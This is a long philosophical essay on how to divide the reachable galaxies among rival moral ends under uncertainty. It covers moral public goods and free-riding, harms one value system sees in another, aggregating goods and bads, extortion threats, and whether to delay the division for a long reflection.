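Davidson and colleagues describe another kind of trade, in which the gains grow with the number of people taking part. Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with something everybody values, such as civilisations of happy people. Davidson and colleagues call the shared good "consensium". Each person values a galaxy of her own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and the value of each grows in proportion to the number of galaxies. Acting alone, everybody chooses simulations and gets one unit of value. If they all agree to create consensium, each gets a million galaxies worth a thousandth of a unit apiece, or 1,000 units.

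Davidson and colleagues call consensium a moral public good, something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whether or not they benefit from it themselves. They take the term from Paul Christiano and trace the idea to the economist Milton Friedman, who argued in 1962 that people might willingly pay to relieve poverty if everyone else did too. An agreement to contribute is worthwhile once the number of contributors exceeds the ratio of the private good's value to the shared good's value. In the galaxy example, this takes just over a thousand people.

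A second example gives an economy $100 trillion to spend. A person who spends x dollars on her own basic needs and y dollars on private simulations, in a world that spends g dollars in total on the shared good, has a satisfaction of

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Spending on basic needs has steeply diminishing returns, and spending on everything else has linear returns. A dollar spent on private simulations does a person five billion times as much good as a dollar spent on the shared good.

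| Who controls the money | Basic needs | Private simulations | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Everything else | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A person acting alone spends $400 on basic needs, because any further dollar does her more good spent on simulations. In the second row, each person has $10,000, so she spends the other $9,600 on simulations. When all ten billion people act together, the shared good receives $10 billion for every dollar each of them gives. That $10 billion adds 0.05 to each person's satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Everybody therefore stops buying simulations, cuts spending on basic needs to $100 and gives the rest to the shared good. Each person's satisfaction rises from 260 to 505.

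Davidson and colleagues conclude that distributing power widely is better, as long as people can coordinate. They also think people's selfishness may matter less than which goods they value in common, since even a weak shared preference can lead people to spend nearly everything on those goods.

### Why people might not pay

Each person would do better still if everyone else contributed and she didn't. In the third row of the table, someone who secretly goes back to spending $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on simulations would have a satisfaction of about 755 instead of 505, because losing her contribution hardly reduces the shared good. If everybody reasons this way, nobody contributes and everyone's satisfaction falls back to 260.

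Davidson and colleagues had hoped that voluntary contracts would solve this free-rider problem once superintelligent systems made bargaining easy and promises reliable. One such contract is an assurance contract, under which people pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires every signature, one stubborn or confused person can block it. If it requires 90%, each person may hope the others will reach the threshold without her.

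In one model, 1,000 people each value the shared good at 1% of the private one, and a contract takes effect only if at least 90% sign. In one equilibrium, each person signs with a probability of about 89.5%, and the contract succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% of the private one, it would succeed 99% of the time. If they valued it at 0.001%, it would succeed only 0.001% of the time, even though success would give each signer $900 worth of benefit for $1.

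Advanced technology could make the problem worse. Someone who expects such a contract could alter her mind to stop caring about the shared good. The organisers would then leave her out, and her original self would get what it wanted without contributing. For now, Davidson and colleagues favour taxation, though they admit it forces people to pay for things they may not value.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds could remove the temptation to free-ride. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many distant beings who make decisions much as you do. Choosing the shared good is then evidence that they choose it too, even though you can't influence them. If you treat this evidence as a reason to act, you can't expect others like you to contribute while you refuse, so even a dictator would have a reason to contribute to shared goods. But many philosophers reject this way of making decisions,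 and it's hard to know how closely anyone else's choices match your own.

The result also fails for some kinds of preference. Many people seem to spend a fixed share of their income on shared goods whatever the price. For example, they rarely give a larger share after learning that charities are far more effective than they had thought, even though this makes the shared good cheaper in effect.

Spreading power more widely can also reduce spending on the shared good when private wants are satiable. Suppose there are 10,000 units of resources, and private spending is worthless to a person after the first unit. A dictator who cares slightly about the shared good spends one unit on himself and 9,999 on the shared good. If 1,000 people share the resources, and cooperation still doesn't make the shared good worth more to them than their first private unit, they spend 1,000 units on themselves and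 only 9,000 on the shared good.

Some readers doubt that the required preferences are common. A commenter on Christiano's post *moral public goods* argued that if donors really valued a world without extreme poverty for its own sake, they would try harder to organise joint action. On this view, much giving is about seeing oneself as a good person. Davidson and colleagues classify the feeling of being a good person as a private good, because only people who contribute can enjoy it.

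People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Davidson and colleagues imagine a nationalist who values benefits to his nation 100 times as much as consensium. If a tenth of the world's people share his nationalism, he gains ten times as much from an agreement with them as from one with everybody.

### Do the three ends share such a good?

The thousandfold gain in the galaxy example comes from giving up simulations that only one person values. Hedonists who agree on which experiences are best can't make this gain among themselves, because they already value bliss equally no matter whose resources produce it. The same is true among pluralists who agree with one another, and among perfectionists who do. The gain from a good that all three groups share therefore depends on the number of groups, however many people belong to each. With three groups, the average gain is at most threefold,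 the same limit that applies to hybrids.

Smaller gains are still possible. Suppose that hedonists own 50% of the galaxies, pluralists 30% and perfectionists 20%, and that galaxies devoted to a shared good are 40% as valuable to each group as galaxies devoted to its own ideal. Hedonists would refuse to convert everything, since that would reduce their value from 50% of the maximum to 40%. But each group could convert an amount equal to 20% of all the galaxies. The shared good would then fill 60% of them and be worth 24% of the maximum to each group. Each group would gain four percentage points, leaving hedonists with 54%, pluralists with 34% and perfectionists with 24%.

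Some deal of this kind is possible whenever a shared good's scores on the three views add up to more than 1, because each group can contribute in proportion to how much it values the result. A lone decision-maker with credences of 50%, 30% and 20% would reject the same good, because its expected value is 0.4 and she expects 0.5 from putting everything into the hedonistic end. A society of people who are sure of their views might therefore choose the shared good when one uncertain person would not.

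The candidates for a good that serves several ends are not very promising, at least for hedonists. Davidson and colleagues suggest civilisations full of joy, adventure, connection and beauty, which is roughly the pluralist's ideal. Hedonists would value only the joy, and if the best pleasures are as specific as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, such a civilisation might contain very little of the pleasure its resources could have produced. All three groups would devote resources to protecting the cosmos from disasters such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would destroy everything it reached, but that doesn't settle how to use the galaxies once they are safe.

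Knowledge and engineering may offer more overlap. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that whatever people want in the future, their plans will probably involve learning and building things. A hedonist would have to solve extremely hard problems to fill billions of galaxies with bliss, and a perfectionist could admire the solutions. A perfectionist who judges a world by its single greatest achievement might even consider the settlement of the cosmos to be that achievement. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn, however, that people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who value it for its own sake. A hedonist would stop doing research once further discoveries no longer increased pleasure, and most of the hedonist's galaxies would then contain nothing for a perfectionist to value.

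Pluralism and perfectionism have more in common with each other than either has with hedonism. If a design scored 0.9 on both, and the two views had a combined credence of 0.5, they would contribute 0.45 to its expected value. The design would then beat devoting all resources to the hedonistic end if it scored more than 0.1 on the hedonistic view. To reach that score, minds that learn, love and achieve difficult things would need to produce more than a tenth as much pleasure per unit of energy as minds designed for pleasure alone.

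## What if one end's ideal is bad by another's standards?

So far we have assumed that a galaxy devoted to the wrong end is at worst worth nothing. But on some moral views, a galaxy devoted to certain other ends would be worse than an empty one.

Suffering-focused views, which put preventing suffering ahead of creating happiness, are the clearest case. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) puts the chance that human settlement of space would cause more suffering than it prevented at about 70%. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, simulate evolution with its short and painful lives, or run software that can suffer. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds, so total suffering would rise unless hardly any of them suffered.

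On the most extreme view of this kind, no amount of happiness can make up for one person's misery. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* illustrates this with Ursula Le Guin's story of a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Someone who rejects that bargain might also reject galaxies full of happy people if they contained one such child.

Some environmentalists object to settlement for other reasons. Stoner's *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* describes theories that imply a duty to leave Mars alone, including one that requires awe and humility towards nature. Other environmentalists disagree. Owe's *Greening the Universe* argues for expanding into space to protect and continue the story of Earth's ecosphere.

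The three main ends can conflict in this way too. People who strive also fail, grieve and get hurt, so a hedonist who counts pain heavily might prefer an empty galaxy to a pluralist's. A perfectionist might tolerate even more pain. The philosopher Derek Parfit once proposed a form of perfectionism on which losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse, even if the change greatly benefits people overall. According to Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, he called the view "crazy" and thought it faced many objections, including that it gave too little weight to suffering. Conversely, some pluralists and perfectionists would find a galaxy of engineered bliss degrading. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that lives designed for one idea of well-being might get worse by the standards of another.

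### How much harm is too much

Suppose a decision-maker has credence p in end A and 1 − p in end B. A unit of resources spent on B is worth 1 on B's view and −c on A's. The expected value of spending it on B is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × c,

which is positive only if c is less than (1 − p)/p. If p is 0.7, c must be below 0.43. The limit is 1 when the two views are equally credible, and 0.11 when p is 0.9.

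Passing this test makes spending on B better than leaving the resources unused, but not necessarily better than spending them on A. The test therefore settles the matter only when more resources wouldn't serve A, as with a suffering reducer who mainly wants galaxies left empty. Even a small p can then be decisive. At 1% credence in A, the limit on c is 99, so leaving the galaxies empty is better if settlement is a hundred times as bad by A's standards as it is good by B's. On the extreme view about misery, c is infinite, and any nonzero credence in A is enough. Anyone who thinks improbable theories with enormous stakes shouldn't determine a decision has to resist this conclusion too.

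However, aliens might settle a galaxy that humans leave empty. Suppose that human settlers would cause half as much suffering as aliens, and that aliens would come only if humans stayed away. The Center on Long-Term Risk's figures then imply that a suffering reducer should favour human settlement if the chance of aliens coming is above 50%. If there is also an even chance that human settlers will lose their humane values and become as bad as the aliens, the threshold rises to 75%.

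When both ends can use more resources, harm to A reduces B's share. Suppose p is 0.7, each end's value grows with the square root of its own share, and the harm to A is proportional to B's share. Without harm, B should get about 16% of the surplus. If giving B everything would be worth −0.43 on A's view, B's best share falls to 5%, and at −1 it falls to 2%. B still gets something because its first galaxies are worth much more than the average one.

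Harm can also change which end should receive everything. With linear value and the usual credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, giving everything to the hedonistic end has an expected value of 0.5. If pluralism and perfectionism both count bliss galaxies as degrading, and value each at −c, this falls to 0.5 − 0.5c. Giving everything to the pluralist end, which has an expected value of 0.3, is then better if c is above 0.4.

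Even a small amount of suffering can outweigh a lot of happiness if suffering counts for much more. In unpublished draft work, MacAskill estimates that someone uncertain about morality should give bads such as suffering roughly four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness. A galaxy with nine units of happiness for each unit of suffering would clearly be good at a weight of four, but slightly worse than an empty galaxy at a weight of ten.

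### When a split cancels itself out

Dividing resources between two ends can waste them if each end is bad by the other's standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) imagines two colleagues, one about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and the other $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would largely cancel out, and both colleagues would prefer that the $2,000 go to Oxfam. An agreement to give it there can suit both even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each would then see the two original donations as worth a total of $500 to their own cause, so a dollar to Oxfam would need to do only a little more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that cause. In 2012 a website called Repledge planned to match Republican and Democratic donations and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before arranging any trades.

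The same arithmetic applies to galaxies. Suppose two groups own half the galaxies each, and each group values its own ideal at 1 and the other's at −c. If both pursue their own ideals, each group gets (1 − c)/2 of the value it would get if all the galaxies served its ideal. Filling every galaxy with a hybrid that both groups value at h is better for both if h is greater than (1 − c)/2. If c is 0.5, h only has to exceed 0.25, compared with 0.5 if the groups are indifferent to each other's ideals. If c is 1, any hybrid that both groups consider better than nothing will do. The worse each group considers the other's ideal, the stronger the case for even a mediocre compromise.

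Compromise can also help when the conflict is only partial. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists want to leave nature undisturbed, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. A winner-takes-all contest would be worth 50 to each side on average. If the welfarists instead use only the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain.

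### Adding up goods and bads

A moral view also needs a rule for combining the good and bad parts of a future. On a linear view, one subtracts the bad from the good. On a view with a ceiling, the result depends on whether one subtracts the bad before or after applying the ceiling.

MacAskill and Moorhouse compare two methods of combining goods and bads. Separate aggregation applies the bounded function to the total goods and the total bads separately, then combines the results. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the function to the difference. They consider a choice between a future with ten units of good and one of bad, and a future with five units of good and none of bad.

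Suppose each unit of good closes half the remaining gap to a ceiling of 1, and each unit of bad closes half the remaining gap to a floor of −1.

| | 10 goods, 1 bad | 5 goods, 0 bads |
|---|---|---|
| Separate aggregation | 0.999 − 0.5 = 0.499 | 0.969 |
| Joint aggregation | 0.998 (value of 9 goods) | 0.969 |

Joint aggregation favours the larger future, but separate aggregation favours the purer one. Under separate aggregation, the last five goods add almost nothing because the total is already near the ceiling, while the first bad takes away half a unit of value.

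### One star in 10²²

This has a surprising consequence for views that put a low ceiling on the difference our civilisation can make, so that a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves at least half of the possible value. Suppose such a view treats goods and bads symmetrically and aggregates them separately. Then one star system full of bads must produce at least half of the possible disvalue. If a civilisation fills all 10²² reachable stars and devotes one part in 10²² of its resources to bads, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads −0.5 or worse, so the bads cancel at least half of the achievable value. The same fraction of today's global wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

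Many people think the worst possible future is further below extinction than the best is above it. If it is ten times as far from extinction as the best, a nineteenth of a star system's worth of bads can be enough to cancel half the value.

Parfit described an earlier form of the problem, which he called the Absurd Conclusion. It affects views on which extra good lives add less and less value within a given period, while bad lives always count in full. In his example, nearly everyone in an enormous population lives very well, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. These views imply that the outcome is very bad if all these people live in the same century, but very good if they are spread over ten billion centuries.

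Beard and Kaczmarek point out that treating space and time alike doesn't remove the difficulty, because copying a good population can still make the world worse. Suppose the goods of civilisations around n stars are worth n/(n + 1) in total, while each star adds one millionth of a unit of bad, with no limit on the total bad. Value peaks at about a thousand stars, falls back to zero at a million, and is hugely negative at 10²². On this view, settling a few stars would be wonderful, but settling them all in exactly the same way would be catastrophic.

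Parfit's answer was to remove the limit on the value of good lives, so that proportions matter again. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of adding 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. This is also a ratio of one to ten billion, and someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally and adds them up would think the future only slightly worse.

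### The trouble with netting first

Joint aggregation avoids the extreme sensitivity to bads, but MacAskill and Moorhouse object that it makes the value of the future depend on tiny changes in the balance. Suppose N units of good offset one unit of bad. Then a million galaxies of bads and N million galaxies of goods cancel out, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would turn it into a mostly great future. It seems very odd that one star could matter so much beside millions of galaxies, at least half of which may be full of flourishing lives.

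A floor on badness also creates a problem. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) is a draft theory on which near-copies of an experience add less and less value. This applies to suffering too, so once a world contains enough suffering, adding more of a similar kind hardly makes it worse. The draft calls this the "cheap suffering" problem and shows that it affects any view with a floor. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. Such a view can recommend a plan that adds one barely happy life in the first case and a trillion suffering lives in the second.

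Without a floor on how bad a world can be, even a tiny chance of enough suffering can outweigh near-certain bliss. The draft concludes that one must accept this fanaticism, accept that additional suffering can count for little, or stop maximising expected value. It calls its treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against its own theory.

### A ban on the worst uses

If one end is harmful enough, whether to include it can matter more than how to divide resources among the others. Suppose a decision-maker has only one-in-a-million credence in the symmetric, separately aggregating view, and scales it so that its ceiling is worth as much as the whole surplus on a linear view. Giving a single galaxy to an end that this view considers bad would fill about 500 billion star systems with bads and wipe out nearly all the value of the future on that view. The expected loss is about one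 millionth of the value of the whole surplus. If the harmful end is linear, its gain from one galaxy is at most one part in 20 billion, so the expected loss is at least 20,000 times larger than the gain.

Bads can also dominate on linear views if they are intense or take few resources to produce. If an owner with 0.1% of the galaxies fills them with something a thousand times as bad per galaxy as the best use is good, the harm equals the value of the entire surplus put to its best use. By comparison, shifting the division among the other owners from 50/30/20 to 60/25/15 would change each end's share by at most ten percentage points.

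This supports a rule that applies to everyone, such as a ban on creating lives of extreme suffering. Suffering reducers might accept settlement in return. The Center on Long-Term Risk recommends such a bargain because opponents of settlement have little chance of stopping it but a better chance of getting safeguards, such as limits on spreading wild animals and simulating suffering. Suffering reducers would also benefit if settlement turned out to reduce suffering. Others think fears about settlement are exaggerated. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, accepts that any discussion of settlement should include the risk of vast suffering, but warns that sceptical arguments could delay or prevent future flourishing.

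The rule has to be narrow, because if anyone could prohibit whatever they considered bad, suffering reducers could forbid settlement, pluralists could forbid engineered bliss and hedonists could forbid painful striving, leaving almost nothing to divide. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. A prohibition on torture is much easier to defend, because torture is terrible by the standards of all three ends and hardly anyone thinks it good.

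Even a popular rule might lack funding, because preventing a galaxy of torture is a moral public good and so faces the free-rider problem that Davidson and colleagues describe. Taxation could help only while the owners share a government. Once the expansion of space has cut them off from one another, nobody could collect the tax, so the settlers would need the rule and a way to enforce it from the start.

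### Threats

People who know what others consider terrible could also use that knowledge to extort resources from them. They would commit to making the world worse by their victims' standards unless the victims gave something up. The victims would be worse off than if the two sides had never met, whether or not they gave in, whereas both sides of an ordinary trade expect to be better off.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even small risks of people carrying out threats could eliminate much of the expected gain from compromise. The size of the loss depends on the moral view. If a small but meaningful fraction of all resources went into executed threats, the future could still be mostly great on a view with a ceiling and joint aggregation, provided bads didn't weigh much more than goods. With separate aggregation, goods and bads would both reach their limits, so the future would be worth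 nothing at best, and less than nothing if bads had a lower floor or no floor. Extortion can do damage even if nobody carries out a threat, because people with good values may be less willing to make threats and could gradually lose most of their resources to those who do.

Few people have published research on the problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill say researchers are reluctant to share their work because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely. They also say they have not looked into the problem deeply themselves. They recommend trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires large sacrifices. A ban on creating terrible lives would help, because it would apply whether someone created them for their own sake or to pressure others. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every group would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or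 that such a system would be stable. A group that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to refuse.

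## Should the division wait until more is known?

Every comparison so far took the decision-maker's credences as fixed. She could instead leave the surplus alone for a while, study the moral questions, and divide it once she knows more.

### What better evidence is worth

Suppose she has credence 0.6 in one linear end and 0.4 in another, and resources given to either are worth nothing by the other's standards. Giving everything to the likelier end now has an expected value of 0.6, and an even split has 0.5. If she waits, a period of study will identify the correct end nine times in ten, whichever end that is. If waiting uses up a fraction d of the resources and she then gives the rest to the end it identifies, the expected value is 0.9(1 − d), which is more than 0.6 as long as d is below a third.

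The study won't make her certain. If it favours the likelier end, her credence in that end rises to 93%, and if it favours the other, her credence in that one rises to 86%. Waiting also raises expected value for someone who follows Proportionality, from 0.52 to 0.82 before any losses.

Some evidence is too weak to be worth waiting for. Suppose the study is right only 55% of the time. A result in favour of the less likely end would raise her credence in it from 40% to 45%, so she would still back the other end, but with fewer galaxies. With two linear ends, a study helps only if its chance of being right is higher than her credence in the end she favours. Even a study that is right 90% of the time is useless to someone who starts out 95% sure of hedonism. She does worse still if she trusts and follows a study that is no better than a coin toss, because she then expects 0.5, less than if she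 had never waited.

The comparison changes when value is concave, because a split already secures part of the value on both views.

| Value of a share x | Best choice now | After the study, before losses | Waiting wins if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 0.60 | 0.90 | 33% |
| Square root: x^0.5 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 37% |
| Quickly satisfied: 1 − e^(−10x) | 0.993 | 0.996 | 10% |

Under square-root value, the study adds less, but losing resources also reduces value less, and the largest loss worth accepting for the study is slightly larger than in the linear case. Weak evidence also has some use, because she can adjust the shares a little instead of having to switch ends. A study that is right 55% of the time is worth losing up to about 0.8% of the resources. If both ends are quickly satisfied, learning more makes hardly any difference.

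She could also start now and change course later. Suppose she gives everything to the likelier end and, if the study favors the other, converts it, wasting a fraction k of the resources. She expects 0.54 + 0.36(1 − k). If waiting would have wasted 1%, starting early is better only if k is below 2.5%. In general, conversion has to waste less than two and a half times what waiting would, which is a demanding condition if waiting wastes little.

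### Galaxies out of reach and stars burning unused

On Ord's figures, the expansion of space carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, which is an enormous loss in absolute terms but about one part in five billion of the total. A million years of delay would lose around 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. In the linear example, the loss wouldn't reach a third for roughly two billion years. A million-year study would lower the value of waiting from 0.9 to 0.8998. Even a study that raised her chance of choosing correctly from 60% to 61% would be worth a delay of about 80 million years.

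These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, keeps its present strength. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that a survey of millions of galaxies suggests the universe is not expanding as standard theory predicts. A few months earlier, however, Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported that the acceleration continues. If dark energy is fading, galaxies will move out of reach more slowly, and waiting will lose fewer resources than Ord's figures imply. The new data also hint at a remote possibility that the universe will eventually collapse, in which case the surplus would have to be used before then.

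Waiting also wastes starlight. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a million-year delay wastes about a ten-thousandth of its output, and the smallest stars last for trillions of years. Much of this waste is unavoidable, because even at the speed of light, ships would need about 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies. Setting out a million years later makes little difference to what they find.

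### Settlers who don't wait

The more serious danger is that somebody else leaves first. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to move resources across light years in plain view, with information about the target years out of date, and the defender could surround the system with dust that would wreck any fast-moving ship. If he is right, whoever arrives first could keep a system indefinitely. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy beyond.

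Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that some group breaks the arrangement, takes everything, and does nothing of value with it. Waiting for the 90% study is better than choosing now only if the arrangement has at least a two-thirds chance of lasting until the study ends, which limits the study to about 4,000 years. If cosmic expansion were the only loss from waiting, the limit would be two billion years. The 1% is invented, but any plausible figure for political breakdown gives a far shorter limit than cosmic expansion does.

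People have divided territory before they understood it. As *Carving up the future* recounts, Spain and Portugal agreed a line through the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle independently, it could become far harder to get everyone to agree to a period of reflection. The prospect of a permanent division could itself set off that rush. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, argues that people will work very hard to avoid ending up in a permanent underclass. Racing might also waste the resources being divided if settlers burn whole stars to make their ships slightly faster, though nobody knows how much energy they could usefully burn this way.

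Somebody has to restrain the settlers while the study lasts. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent guard strong enough to overrule the colony it travels with. The guard would enforce a short code against seizing others' resources, endangering the universe or creating vast suffering. Launches might have to wait until people had reflected enough to settle the code. Forethought admits that the code would itself be a kind of lock-in, and suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted out of contact. It would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the narrow code.

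### Small commitments that expire

A decision-maker could give each end a small allocation for a limited time and leave the rest uncommitted. Giving two ends 300,000 galaxies each would take 0.003% of the surplus. The satiable end from the earlier example, which called for about 276,000, would have nearly everything it could use. The linear ends would have trial regions, where builders could find out how much energy bliss takes and whether blissful minds can also understand anything.

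MacAskill recommends explicitly temporary commitments for questions like this one, which nobody yet has the wisdom to decide. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global satellite communications network, started under interim agreements, and their being temporary helped bring other countries in. Negotiations on permanent terms began after five years, and the terms took effect four years later. One drawback MacAskill sees is that people might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever an agreement came up for renewal.

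Trial regions would have a further problem because they would contain minds. A budget can be returned to the common pool, but almost everyone would consider it monstrous to end a billion blissful lives to reclaim their energy. The allocation would stay reversible only if whoever creates a mind had to set aside enough to support it, as with a guaranteed income. The minds would also join the debate about what to do next, with opinions shaped by their designers.

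Another possibility is to claim galaxies early and decide later how to use them. MacAskill notes that a small craft could build a telescope array on arrival and wait for instructions. But this would not work for the galaxies that a million-year wait would forfeit, because a signal sent after the wait could not reach them either. Ships would have to leave for them before the decision was made, and their passengers would have to reflect on the question themselves because they would never learn the outcome.

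### Who would do the reflecting?

The best-known proposal is the long reflection, which Ord set out in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keep it there, then take its time working out what it wants, and only then set about achieving it. Supporters have suggested periods ranging from centuries to a million years (Effective Altruism Forum, *Long reflection*). Ord wants people to be confident in the broad shape of their aims before each step that could be irreversible, but he doesn't ask for complete agreement.

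*For A Deep Reflection* argues for reflecting before settling space. Past societies that settled it without reflecting would have taken slavery with them, and we have little reason to think that we are the first generation without comparable errors. The paper adds that some of the most valuable uses of resources may be strange, such as creating odd kinds of digital mind capable of the greatest joy, and that nobody would support them until someone had thought hard about them.

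Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, replies that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that can't practically be undone. Stopping this for centuries would require an authority to intrude on people's lives far more than preventing nuclear war would, and Hanson thinks that authority could fairly be called a world government. People would also get used to a static world of discussion. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it, perhaps forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why anyone who could manage 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop. Stocker also objects that a society can't make itself safe without settling questions of global government and space settlement, which are the questions it was supposed to reflect on.

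Waiting could also make moral reasoning worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people reason better about morality in a society that is also solving engineering problems, because engineering spreads logical thinking and raises its status. With no settlement, capped populations and little competition between ideas, bad arguments might survive longer. This would lower the 90% in the worked example.

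MacAskill now prefers a more general idea, which he calls viatopia. It is a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. The risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. A long reflection is one way to achieve viatopia. Viatopia is less vulnerable to Hanson's objection because it doesn't require the world to stand still, but it is less definite about what to do with the galaxies in the meantime.

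### Leaving it to markets and voters

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib call both ideas "faint-heartedly liberal" because they sound liberal in the abstract but could be illiberal in practice. An economy growing at 3% a year would be more than 360 times larger after two centuries, so a 200-year reflection would have to block growth or be overtaken by it. They wonder whether such a reflection would mean banning space settlement. If reflection just means free debate, they note, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligent system could perhaps complete the reflection in an hour, but either society would have to obey its conclusions, which is illiberal, or the system would have to argue for them like everyone else and might persuade hardly anyone.

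They also object to MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia, which requires a society's expected value to be at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power, with a 20% chance of bringing about a society worth 50%, while liberal institutions would certainly bring about one worth 45%. Only the coup offers a chance of viatopia, but its expected value is 10%. This is a good reason not to treat the threshold as a target. It is a weaker objection to keeping options open, since anyone who compares expected values would also reject the coup.

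They propose handing out property rights in medium-sized bundles, even to whoever arrives first, and leaving later changes to trade and democratic government. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once had enormous head starts, and neither dominates its industry today. Democracies also correct mistakes without knowing the right answer in advance, because voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge.

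The growth objection has less force for a civilisation that already has nearly every technology. Such a civilisation would grow mainly by settling more space, and people would be reflecting on how to do that. Error correction is also limited. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that past moral progress often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. People who don't exist can't complain, and designers could make digital minds that never complain. If pluralism is true and hedonists have filled the galaxies with bliss, voters there won't notice the mistake.

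Goldstein and Salib measure welfare by people's preferences in their case for markets, and they concede that permanently fixed values might be more worrying if welfare consists of objective goods such as pleasure, art or friendship. The hedonistic, pluralist and perfectionist ends are all objective goods of this kind. Markets would deliver what the owners of galaxies want, which could be any of these three ends or none of them.

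### If reflection doesn't converge

All these proposals are more attractive if careful thinkers end up agreeing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles a slight difference in direction puts them far apart. Humanity has done so little moral reflection that present agreement may only show that everyone is still near the start.

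Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad logic, but people would choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. They might also ignore the advice. Someone may suspect that after countless years of reflection she would see no reason to favour her partner over a stranger, and still buy her partner a birthday present. If there are objective moral truths, people may find them alien and avoid learning them. If there are none, people have no shared standard for how to reflect and no obvious reason to reach the same conclusions.

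Waiting can be worthwhile even if agreement is unlikely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the study produces its 90% verdict, and otherwise the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4. Waiting is then worth 0.63 before losses, and losses from expansion would take more than 200 million years to cancel the advantage. But if the chance of political breakdown is 1% per century, the lower chance of a verdict cuts the longest worthwhile wait from about 4,000 years to fewer than 500. Pessimism about convergence is therefore a reason to reflect for less time, and possibly not at all if the peace is fragile.

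If the study ends without an answer, a lone decision-maker still has credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and must still choose between devoting everything to one end and splitting. A society of owners might be worse off, since its members could become surer of different ends and have less to offer one another in trade. But they would have gained some engineering knowledge from the trial regions that doesn't depend on anyone's moral convictions. If that knowledge favoured a hybrid, the owners might agree on one without agreeing on why it is good.
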